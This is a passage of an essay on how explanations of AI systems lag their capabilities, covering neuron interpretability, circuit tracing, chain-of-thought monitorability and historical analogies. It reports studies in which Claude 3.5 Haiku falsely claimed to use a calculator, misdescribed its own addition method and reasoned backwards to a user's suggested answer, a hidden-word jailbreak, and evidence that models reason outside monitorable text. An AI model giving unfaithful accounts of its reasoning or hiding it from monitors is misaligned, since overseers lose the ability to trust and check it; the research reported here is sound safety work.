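His first premise is that researchers misread the standard examples. *推翻一切！* (高, 2026), an account of the essay in the Chinese technology press, reports that his team visualised the cat-and-car unit again with a method that stayed closer to how real photographs activate it, and also looked for what suppresses it. Foxes' faces, jets of flame and the pointed fronts of cars activate the unit, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it, so Cammarata concludes that it detects a V shape. The older visualisations showed whiskers and fur because ImageNet contains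 so many photographs of animals that the search for a strongly activating image tended to drift towards animals.

According to Cammarata, the "dog" units in the 2019 circuit respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera. This can be a car or a dog, and later circuits for both use the information. He also reports that no later unit responds to the combination of dog units that was supposed to store the car, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. This is a serious problem for the 2020 interpretation because, in the three-feature example, the stored point is useless unless a later neuron multiplies it by the right direction.

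The V shape finding is less certain, because a name that covers foxes, flames and cars might just be a broader label for another list of things. Like the curve detectors, it needs testing on drawn shapes, in this case ones that resemble neither cats nor cars.

### Retraining InceptionV1

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to network design, keeping its size and training photographs the same, and judges 99 to 100 per cent of the units in that layer easily interpretable. He attributes the earlier difficulty to design faults that made deep layers learn badly, and to weak tools that made those layers look worse.

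He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small network, one unit covers many kinds of car, while a large network has separate units for particular kinds. Under superposition, unrelated things would instead have shared units in the small networks as space ran out.

高 describes a harsher version of this test, in which Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He chose a layer that signals could not bypass. All ten units were readable, and one of them detected the curves that ten units had detected before. But curves appear in many photographs, and superposition helps only with rare features, so defenders of the idea might not expect much superposition in an early layer. The results from the last layer are better evidence, since particular kinds of car are rare.

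Even if all this is true, Gorton's additional curve detectors still need explaining, because each was spread over several units of the original InceptionV1. A readable network with a better design also doesn't prove that the original was readable. Cammarata answers that when he retrains the original design and follows its least readable units, they begin responding to neighbouring features rather than arbitrary new ones.

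### The audit of a language model

The essay's main evidence about language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Its neurons can have negative as well as positive activations, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

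| Year | Network | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 | A short description predicts activity | About 1.7% of neurons |
| 2023 | One-layer transformer | Score from 0 to 14 for interpretability | Median neuron scored 0 |
| 2026 | Improved InceptionV1, last layer | Easily interpretable | 99–100% of neurons |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | One main job | About 90% of poles |

The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures come from different networks, tools and standards, so the jump between them does not measure progress on a single question. Some of the jump comes from better tools. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to respond to unrelated things until researchers noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". A tool that examined only the preceding words had missed this. But Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage also depends on how many weak activations researchers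 include and what they regard as a single thing.

He attributes most of the remaining cases of seemingly unrelated responses to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends from one pattern to a related one, and then from that one to another. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

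People can find a plausible chain between almost any two things, but researchers can test the idea by following a neuron through training and checking that the intermediate steps appear in the right order. Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever he has looked. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which introduces a Tamil language model, includes a control that offers some reassurance. AI agents labelled neurons from several models without knowing that some were fakes, made by shuffling together text from many different neurons. They found a function in none of the 96 fakes. This shows that the agents don't see patterns in everything, but a neuron that mixes two unrelated topics would be much harder to catch than a random jumble.

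Some neurons do look like such mixtures. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in the smallest Gemma 3 model that responds to both web-page styling and conversational prose, and another that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. These are selected examples from one layer of a very small model, so they do not contradict an estimate of 90 per cent for a large one.

### Predicting and replacing neurons

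The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), put the claims to harder tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a component called the router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations at each step raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. The paper then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most neurons have either one role or one that far outweighs the rest.

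They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a description as vague as "American places" would probably pass it for a neuron that detects Colorado. In a stricter test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The substitution worked for strong activations, where the descriptions are most precise. The researchers also concede that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

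Other groups had been moving toward the same view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which imitate a layer's calculation with a few features at a time, and found that many of their features closely track single neurons. This supports the essay's point, highlighted in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), that autoencoder features were mostly rediscovered neurons.

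In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the running total as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Much apparent polysemanticity may therefore come from describing neurons by their inputs alone.

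### The objections

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports three objections from October. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. He said this before the companion paper appeared, and the claims about neurons that Tigges and colleagues tested are now more than a hunch. It is still unclear whether readable neurons make the underlying problems easier.

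Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and the 90 per cent estimate could both be right, because a neuron can have a clear label while nobody knows how it works with the others. Nanda called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. His team had already decided to judge interpretability by its usefulness, and neurons have a mixed record by that standard. Shone and Dunlap's second article found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind had found autoencoder features disappointing in much the same way.

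In late November, researchers posting as inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the companion paper had measured sparsity in only one model. They tested 23 models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and recorded how many neurons each needed per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of conventional models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

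They also questioned how much of the apparent selectivity comes from the neurons themselves. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple statistical method sorted the tokens into groups as when the router did, which suggests that much of the selectivity comes from the sorting. They had not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. Their study also measures how many neurons matter, not directly how many are readable, and they planned a separate labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure. The count still affects how useful readable neurons are. Even if every label is correct, someone explaining one predicted token in the largest Gemma 3 model would have to combine 286,000 labelled neurons.

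### Labels and computations

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) suggests what explaining the combination would require. It looks for groups of neurons that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. One group of six neurons matters when the model should write "an". Removing them greatly changed the model's predictions, with a median divergence of 4.99 on a scale where 0 means no change. Keeping them and removing all other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers, except four that are always active, gave a divergence of 0.053.

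This comes much closer to explaining the computation than six labels would, because it shows that the group performs the task. The explanation is still incomplete, because the attention heads and the other layers kept working and may have supplied the information that the next word begins with a vowel. Factual answers are even harder to explain. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually takes changes to many neurons, even though most of the neurons involved represent related concepts.

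The companion paper also does not test whether this research achieves its original purpose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one reason for reverse-engineering transformers was to anticipate harmful behaviour. A description that predicts a neuron's activity in ordinary text does not yet predict whether a whole model will behave harmfully in an unfamiliar situation.

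### Which dates change

The date given for explaining the curve detectors still stands, because handwritten weights reproduced their behaviour regardless of their name. Names based on visualisations are less secure. If photographs of animals misled researchers about the cat-and-car unit for years, they may have misled them about other units too. This possibility casts some doubt on Olah's 2020 estimate that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's neurons "quite well".

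The dispute most threatens the superposition explanation. Researchers proposed it for InceptionV1's polysemantic units in 2020, about five and a half years after the network's contest win, and demonstrated it in toy networks in 2022. In 2024, almost ten years after the win, Gorton used autoencoders to split some of the real units into cleaner features, though this does not establish that the network uses those features. If later evidence overturns an explanation, its date no longer counts as the end of the lag. So if Cammarata is right about these units, the lag is at least 12 years and will last until the new reading passes a serious test. The results from toy networks would stand either way.

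The substitution test of November 2026 provided a credible explanation of what many neurons in one current language model represent, six and a half years after GPT-3. The lag between GPT-3 and a mechanistic explanation of it has not ended, because nobody has yet used readable neurons to explain how such a model works out a task from its prompt.

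## Large commercial language models and reasoning models

Readable neurons or features explain a model's answer only if researchers can also follow how one leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace these links in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic had released five months earlier, in October 2024.

### From a replacement model to a graph

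They first trained a transcoder to imitate the model's feed-forward parts. Many of its 30 million features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. Haiku with the transcoder in place of its neurons is the replacement model. Its activity doesn't quite match the original's, so for each prompt the researchers add the difference back in as "errors", which nobody can interpret. They also copy Haiku's attention weights for that prompt and hold them fixed. The input to any feature t is then a simple sum:

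input to t = Σ (activity of earlier feature s × weight from s to t) + contributions from errors and input tokens

An attribution graph shows the features as points and their contributions as arrows, leaving out the weak ones. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path runs from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Another goes straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

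The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the activity of features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Some of their other checks are weaker than they look, because the method guarantees that certain effects inside the network will match the graph. They therefore give the most weight to changes in Haiku's output.

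### Rhymes and sums

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so the model represented possible rhymes before it began the second line, not only when it reached the end. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line leading up to "habit" instead. The same change at other positions had no effect.

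They also inserted features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the next line ended with the corresponding word 70 per cent of the time. This shows that Haiku can write towards a planned word, but not that it always plans one. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the model had no plan in the other poems or the transcoder had no feature for the plan.

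For the sum 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer and leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other handles the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit feature was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of publication, 1995, is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Haiku predicted 1998. A memorised citation would not have changed this way, so the result is good evidence that the model was adding.

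The researchers also asked Haiku how it had worked out 36 + 59. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph shows that Haiku used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately.

The lag is only five months when measured from Haiku, which was not the first language model to add. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers in May 2020, 58 months before this explanation, when it had examples in its prompt. Measuring from GPT-3 assumes that it added in a similar way to Haiku.

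### The other three quarters of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One serious gap is that a graph shows what information attention heads move but not why they move it. In one test, the researchers hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words. Haiku spelled out the word, began to comply with the request, and refused only when it started a new sentence. According to the graph, the refusal came partly from features for the start of a sentence. When the researchers switched these features off, Haiku refused more directly if attention was held fixed, but carried on complying if attention was free to change. Anyone relying on the graph alone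 would have predicted the wrong behaviour, because the deciding step was in attention, which the graph takes as given.

### What training on checkable answers changed

The next milestone was the reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the company's first convincing results with reasoning models to mid-2023. Lags measured from public releases are therefore more than a year shorter than lags measured from the discovery.

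Earlier language models could also reason in writing, but mostly by imitating text that people had written. Reasoning models get further training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums with a known result or programs that must pass a test. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the text of the successful ones more likely. R1's version scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

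advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two attempts out of eight are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. No one grades the steps in between, so any habit that tends to lead to right answers can become more common, including checking a result or starting again. DeepSeek reported that a version of R1 trained without any human examples of reasoning went from 15.6 to 71 per cent on a US school mathematics competition.

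If all eight attempts fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. This suggests that the training mainly strengthens what the model can already do occasionally, although many small improvements could still add up to something new. The benefit extends beyond the subject of the training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites Huan and colleagues' finding that this kind of training on mathematics carries over to other fields better than training on worked examples does, and Cheng and colleagues' finding that the carry-over is uneven.

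### Backtracking and self-checking

Much of the early research on R1 described the text it produced. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) divided its reasoning on four tasks into recurring building blocks and compared them with the stages of human problem-solving. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) counted questions, changes of perspective and disagreements. It found that all three were more common in R1's reasoning and related them to accuracy.

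These counts do not show that the visible habits cause the success. In one of the statistical models in *Societies of Thought*, R1 had an accuracy advantage of 0.253 apart from any effect of its backtracking, while more backtracking went with very slightly lower accuracy (−0.003). Backtracking need not be harmful, since a model may backtrack more when an attempt has already gone wrong. But the result is a reason not to assume that R1 succeeds because it often writes "wait". As late as November 2026, the Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), which introduces a set of more than 23 million logic statements, described it as unclear when written reasoning helps.

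The best evidence about the mechanism comes from a much smaller model. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) trained a model with three billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to write an attempt, check it and try again if it was wrong. Interventions identified a few attention heads that control this check. Many were previous-token heads, a type that also supplies information to induction heads.

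Similar heads turned up in the model before it had any reasoning training, and in a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that training on checkable answers strengthens existing mechanisms. The study came out only seven months after o1. However, checking a Countdown answer means comparing a number with a target already in the prompt. Finding the mistake in a long proof is much harder, and nobody has shown that models use the same heads for it.

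### Whether the text reflects the computation

A chain of thought looks like an explanation that the model supplies without extra work by researchers. If it were reliable, explanations would lag behind capabilities by almost nothing. Lindsey and colleagues compared the reasoning that Haiku wrote out with a graph of its internal computation. Haiku can write out its reasoning but isn't a reasoning model like o1. When a problem required the square root of 64, the graph showed Haiku computing it, as Haiku had written. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't work out directly, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

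In a third version, the prompt included an answer that the user claimed to have worked out by hand. The problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user's answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed it working backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. The researchers then varied the suggested answer, and Haiku's reasoning arrived at the new one each time. On the square-root problem, it still got 8 whatever the user suggested. This test could have failed, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and had built the examples to show it.

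In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in R1's written reasoning 39 per cent of the time and in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25 per cent of the time. Written reasoning can therefore leave out a decisive cause of the answer even when nothing else about it looks wrong.

A model's chain of thought can still be useful for catching misbehaviour, which is a lower standard than explaining an answer because a monitor needs only some visible sign that the model intends harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends investing in such monitoring but warns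 that the opportunity might be fragile.

### The Jacobian lens

If a model doesn't write a step down, researchers have to look for it in the model's internal activity. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced a fairly cheap way to do this. The Jacobian lens turns the activity at a middle layer into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. It starts by measuring how a small change in the running total h at one layer affects the running total after the last layer, at the same position and later ones. The average effect over 1,000 prompts is a grid of numbers, J:

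J = average of ∂(final running total) / ∂h

word scores = U · J · h

U is the model's last step, which converts the final running total into a score for every token. An older method, the logit lens, applies U directly to h, much as Sandmann and colleagues did with the chess network Leela. This works poorly in earlier layers, which represent information in a different format, and J corrects for the difference. Averaging over many prompts separates what the activity generally makes the model more likely to say from how the model uses it in one sentence.

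For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this step, the researchers swapped the strengths of the activity in the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

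The researchers used the name "J-space" for the part of the activity that a few lens words can describe. To compare it with the rest, they found each hidden step with an independent method and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part usually accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

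Other tasks do not depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was working on a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language. When the task was to continue the passage, however, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the strongest lens directions reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected simple classification. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the written text served some of the same function as the J-space.

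The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace, a proposed mechanism by which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. It takes no position on whether models have experiences, and the evidence about reasoning doesn't depend on the comparison.

### What the lens misses

The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's total activity, so the lens leaves most of what a model computes undescribed. It can name only concepts that fit in a single token. "Prompt injection", for instance, appears as two separate words. The output is also an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear without showing how the model relates them. The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and even some later ones make no sense to the researchers.

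The exchanges also fail often. In a test that replaced one country, month, animal or number with another across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 exchanges produced the intended answer, rising to 101 at double strength. Exchanges of numbers failed especially often. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that the lens does not match.

The method was still changing a few months later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the average. Their improved version, which sorts the activity into groups, calculates a separate J for each and largely discards the bad ones, found hidden steps more reliably. Outside attempts to repeat the results have had mixed success. In the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Nanda replicated some of the findings on a model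 with open weights. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports failure on a much older and smaller model, but a small model might lack the structure, so this is weak evidence about Claude.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any working, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Newer models can do longer calculations without written working. In September 2026, Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

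Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), with Pachocki among its authors, examined the causes. It used two indirect measures: how much a model can do without writing its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes when it does. More of either gives a monitor less to rely on. The ability to reason without writing rose as the underlying model's perplexity fell:

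perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 7 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Developers aim to lower perplexity in the first stage of training, so the problem comes with ordinary progress. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their text as they become more intelligent.

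draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that better text prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning, and called on all the leading laboratories to publish their figures. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and differ in other ways, so a correlation between models cannot settle the cause.

The design of the network may also matter. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take before producing a token. Writing gets around this limit because each written step becomes input for the next. A looped transformer passes its intermediate result through the same layers several times, so it can take more steps before writing anything. Astra reportedly has this design, but Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) leaves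 open whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning. On 2 December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported, based on the institute's own pre-release tests, that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening.

These findings mean that text-based explanations go out of date. A description of how R1 backtracks in its written reasoning may remain true of R1 but cover less and less of what its successors do. A short chain of thought no longer suggests that a model did little reasoning. Researchers will need tools that read internal activity, but their current tools work best on short prompts with one or two hidden steps.

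### A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-found proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002. The conjecture concerns problems whose best solution takes too long to find, so people settle for an approximation. One such problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. The proof implies that guaranteeing even 88 per cent for every network is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it unless P equals NP.

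OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, so even someone who can't follow the argument can be sure that the conjecture is true. Understanding the argument takes longer, but mathematicians know how to do it because they can read the whole proof. An expert was able to identify what was new in it within weeks. According to *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

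The proof shows why the construction works but not what led the model to try it, a question that AlphaGo's move 37 also raised. Training on checkable answers helps explain why models have become good at such problems, but not how this model arrived at this idea. A complete record of the model's written reasoning would show the order in which it wrote its ideas down, and could still omit the step that led to the construction.

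Circuit tracing explains one output token at a time, and the Jacobian lens gives a list of words for one position and layer. Neither method has come close to explaining a search of this length. A credible explanation would have to predict, for example, which change to the model's internal activity would have stopped it from finding the construction, and no one has published a test of such a prediction.

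| Kind of explanation | What it covers | First serious test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic, partial | How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers | March 2025, last-digit feature replaced | 58 months after GPT-3, 5 after Haiku |
| Mechanistic, partial | How Haiku plans a rhyme | March 2025, planned words suppressed and inserted | 5 months after Haiku |
| Mechanistic, partial | How a small reasoning model checks Countdown answers | April 2025, interventions on attention heads | 7 months after o1 |
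| Mechanistic, partial | Unwritten steps in Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers | July 2026, concepts exchanged | 9 months after that model |
| Mechanistic | How o1 or R1 solves a hard problem | None | More than 2 years after o1 as of December 2026, open |
| Mechanistic | How OpenAI's model found the Unique Games proof | None | 2 months as of December 2026, open |

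## Older technologies that worked before they were explained

The lags described so far all come from AI, so they can't show whether AI is unusual. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls people's ignorance of how AI systems work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He contrasts these systems with ordinary software, which does what someone programmed it to do, and repeats Olah's remark that people grow AI systems more than they build them.

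People have long used things without knowing why they work. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) summarises a distinction by the economic historian Joel Mokyr between prescriptive knowledge, such as recipes and drawings, and propositional knowledge, which covers why something works. Before the Industrial Revolution, most inventions rested on prescriptive knowledge. Not knowing why something worked could hinder its adoption. In the 19th century, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, and he might have persuaded more colleagues if he had been able to tell them about bacteria.

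### Steam engines

The first Newcomen engine for which there is firm evidence pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley Castle in 1712, according to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Raising water by fire*. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed a piston into the vacuum. The builders knew what every valve and rod did, and natural philosophers already knew about air pressure. But nobody had a theory of how much work a given amount of heat could do, so nobody knew how efficient an engine could become. Early engines turned about 0.5 per cent of their fuel's energy into useful work.

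Engineers improved the steam engine before it was explained, and John Smeaton did so by careful measurement. According to Technics History's *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021), one of his engines delivered 72 horsepower at a Cornish mine in 1775, where two older engines had delivered 60. It burned roughly 60 per cent as much coal as they had, or about half as much per horsepower. James Watt realised in 1765 that heating and cooling the same cylinder at every stroke wasted fuel, and he designed a separate vessel for condensing the steam. He needed another 11 years to get the design into service, mostly, according to Michigan State University, because nobody could make a large cylinder and piston that fitted closely enough.

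In 1824, when steam engines had been in use for more than a century, the French engineer Sadi Carnot wrote in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* that their theory was "very little understood" and that attempts to improve them were "directed almost by chance". He asked whether the work obtainable from heat had a limit, and whether alcohol or mercury vapour would work better than steam.

His answer relied on an ideal engine that can run backwards. Suppose this engine does 10 units of work by moving some heat from a hot body to a cold one. Spending 10 units of work would then return the heat to the hot body. If another engine could get 12 units from the same heat, it could drive the first one backwards and have 2 units left over, with all the heat back where it started. The pair would run for ever on nothing, which Carnot took to be impossible. So no engine can beat the reversible one,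 whatever its fluid or design. Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, stresses how general this is, since only the two temperatures matter. In its later form, with temperatures measured from absolute zero, the limit is:

highest efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

An engine with steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 30°C (303 kelvin) can convert at most 19 per cent of the heat into work. With steam at 200°C, the limit is 36 per cent. An engineer who knows this will try to widen the temperature range instead of looking for a fluid that beats the limit. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine close to Carnot's ideal.

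Carnot wrongly believed that heat was a fluid that passed through the engine undiminished. The engine actually turns some of it into work. Around 1850, Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, corrected his argument. In their version, the impossible pair of engines takes 2 units of heat from the cold body and turns all of it into work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Clausius later used Carnot's principle to define entropy, as *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) describes. Thomson's brother James had also calculated from Carnot's reasoning that pressure should lower the freezing point of water, and in 1850 William confirmed this by measuring the drop.

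That was 138 years after the Dudley engine, but most of the explanations missing in AI are of a different kind. Steam engineers understood the engine's mechanism from the start and lacked only the general theory, whereas researchers lack both for large neural networks.

### Aspirin

In 1763, the Reverend Stone reported giving willow extract, a forerunner of aspirin, to 50 feverish patients. When aspirin went on sale in 1899, doctors knew that it relieved pain, fever and inflammation, and chemists knew its exact structure. But the review *Aspirin* dates the first explanation of how it works to 1971, when John Vane showed that it suppresses the body's production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. A few years later, Philip Majerus and colleagues radioactively labeled one part of the aspirin molecule and tracked it. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose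 Aspirin* credits this experiment with settling the molecular details. The labeled part attaches to cyclooxygenase, an enzyme needed to make prostaglandins, and permanently disables it.

In the meantime, chemists had used aspirin as a model to look for other substances with the same effects. *From NSAIDs to Glucocorticoids and Beyond* lists several successes from the 1940s to the 1960s, including indomethacin.

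Knowing the mechanism let researchers understand how a very small dose of aspirin protects the heart. Platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clots, need the enzyme that aspirin blocks to make a substance that promotes clotting. They can't replace the enzyme, so one dose disables a platelet for the rest of its life, which lasts seven to ten days. Only 10 to 14 per cent of platelets are new each day, and a daily tablet disables those too. The cells that line blood vessels can make fresh enzyme, so they keep producing a substance that opposes clotting, as *The Road to Low-Dose Aspirin Therapy for the Prevention of Preeclampsia* explains. Doctors treating heart patients once gave 900 to 1,500 milligrams and now give 75 to 100. *Anti-platelet drugs and their necessary interaction with endothelial mediators* reports that this cuts dangerous clots by around 30 per cent in people at risk.

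Understanding the mechanism also led to drugs such as celecoxib and rofecoxib, which mainly block one form of the enzyme. But knowing what a drug binds to is not enough to predict all its effects on a patient. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004 after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it.

### General anaesthesia

Doctors were able to give, control and compare anaesthetics without knowing how the drugs work. In October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a surgical patient in a public demonstration in Boston. Within about a year, the London physician John Snow had described the stages that patients pass through and designed an inhaler to control the strength of the vapour. Since the 1960s, anaesthetists have compared inhaled anaesthetics by the concentration at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin.

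Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it an animal needs. This rule holds over a huge range of strengths, and it persuaded many researchers that anaesthetics act by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics inhibit a protein with no fat present, and that their strength in this test matches their strength in animals. The rule was a good predictor, but it fitted an explanation based on proteins just as well as the one based on membranes.

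In 2003, researchers found more direct evidence by changing a single amino acid in one receptor in mice, which made the animals much less sensitive to two injected anaesthetics, propofol and etomidate. Editing one part of a neural network and predicting the result is the same kind of test. The finding gave chemists a target for new drugs, though anaesthetists still adjust doses largely by monitoring the patient. Ether and its modern replacements seem to act on several targets, and researchers have not settled how any of these drugs removes consciousness.

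### The alchemy dispute

Steam engines came into the argument about AI in December 2017, at the machine-learning conference then called NIPS. Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting an award for an older paper with Ben Recht, said machine learning had become alchemy, relying on tricks that worked for reasons nobody understood. Synced (2017) reported the remark and the angry response from Yann LeCun of Facebook. One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a way of rescaling a network's activations during training. In another, just changing the order in which a computer added up numbers could lead training to a very different result.

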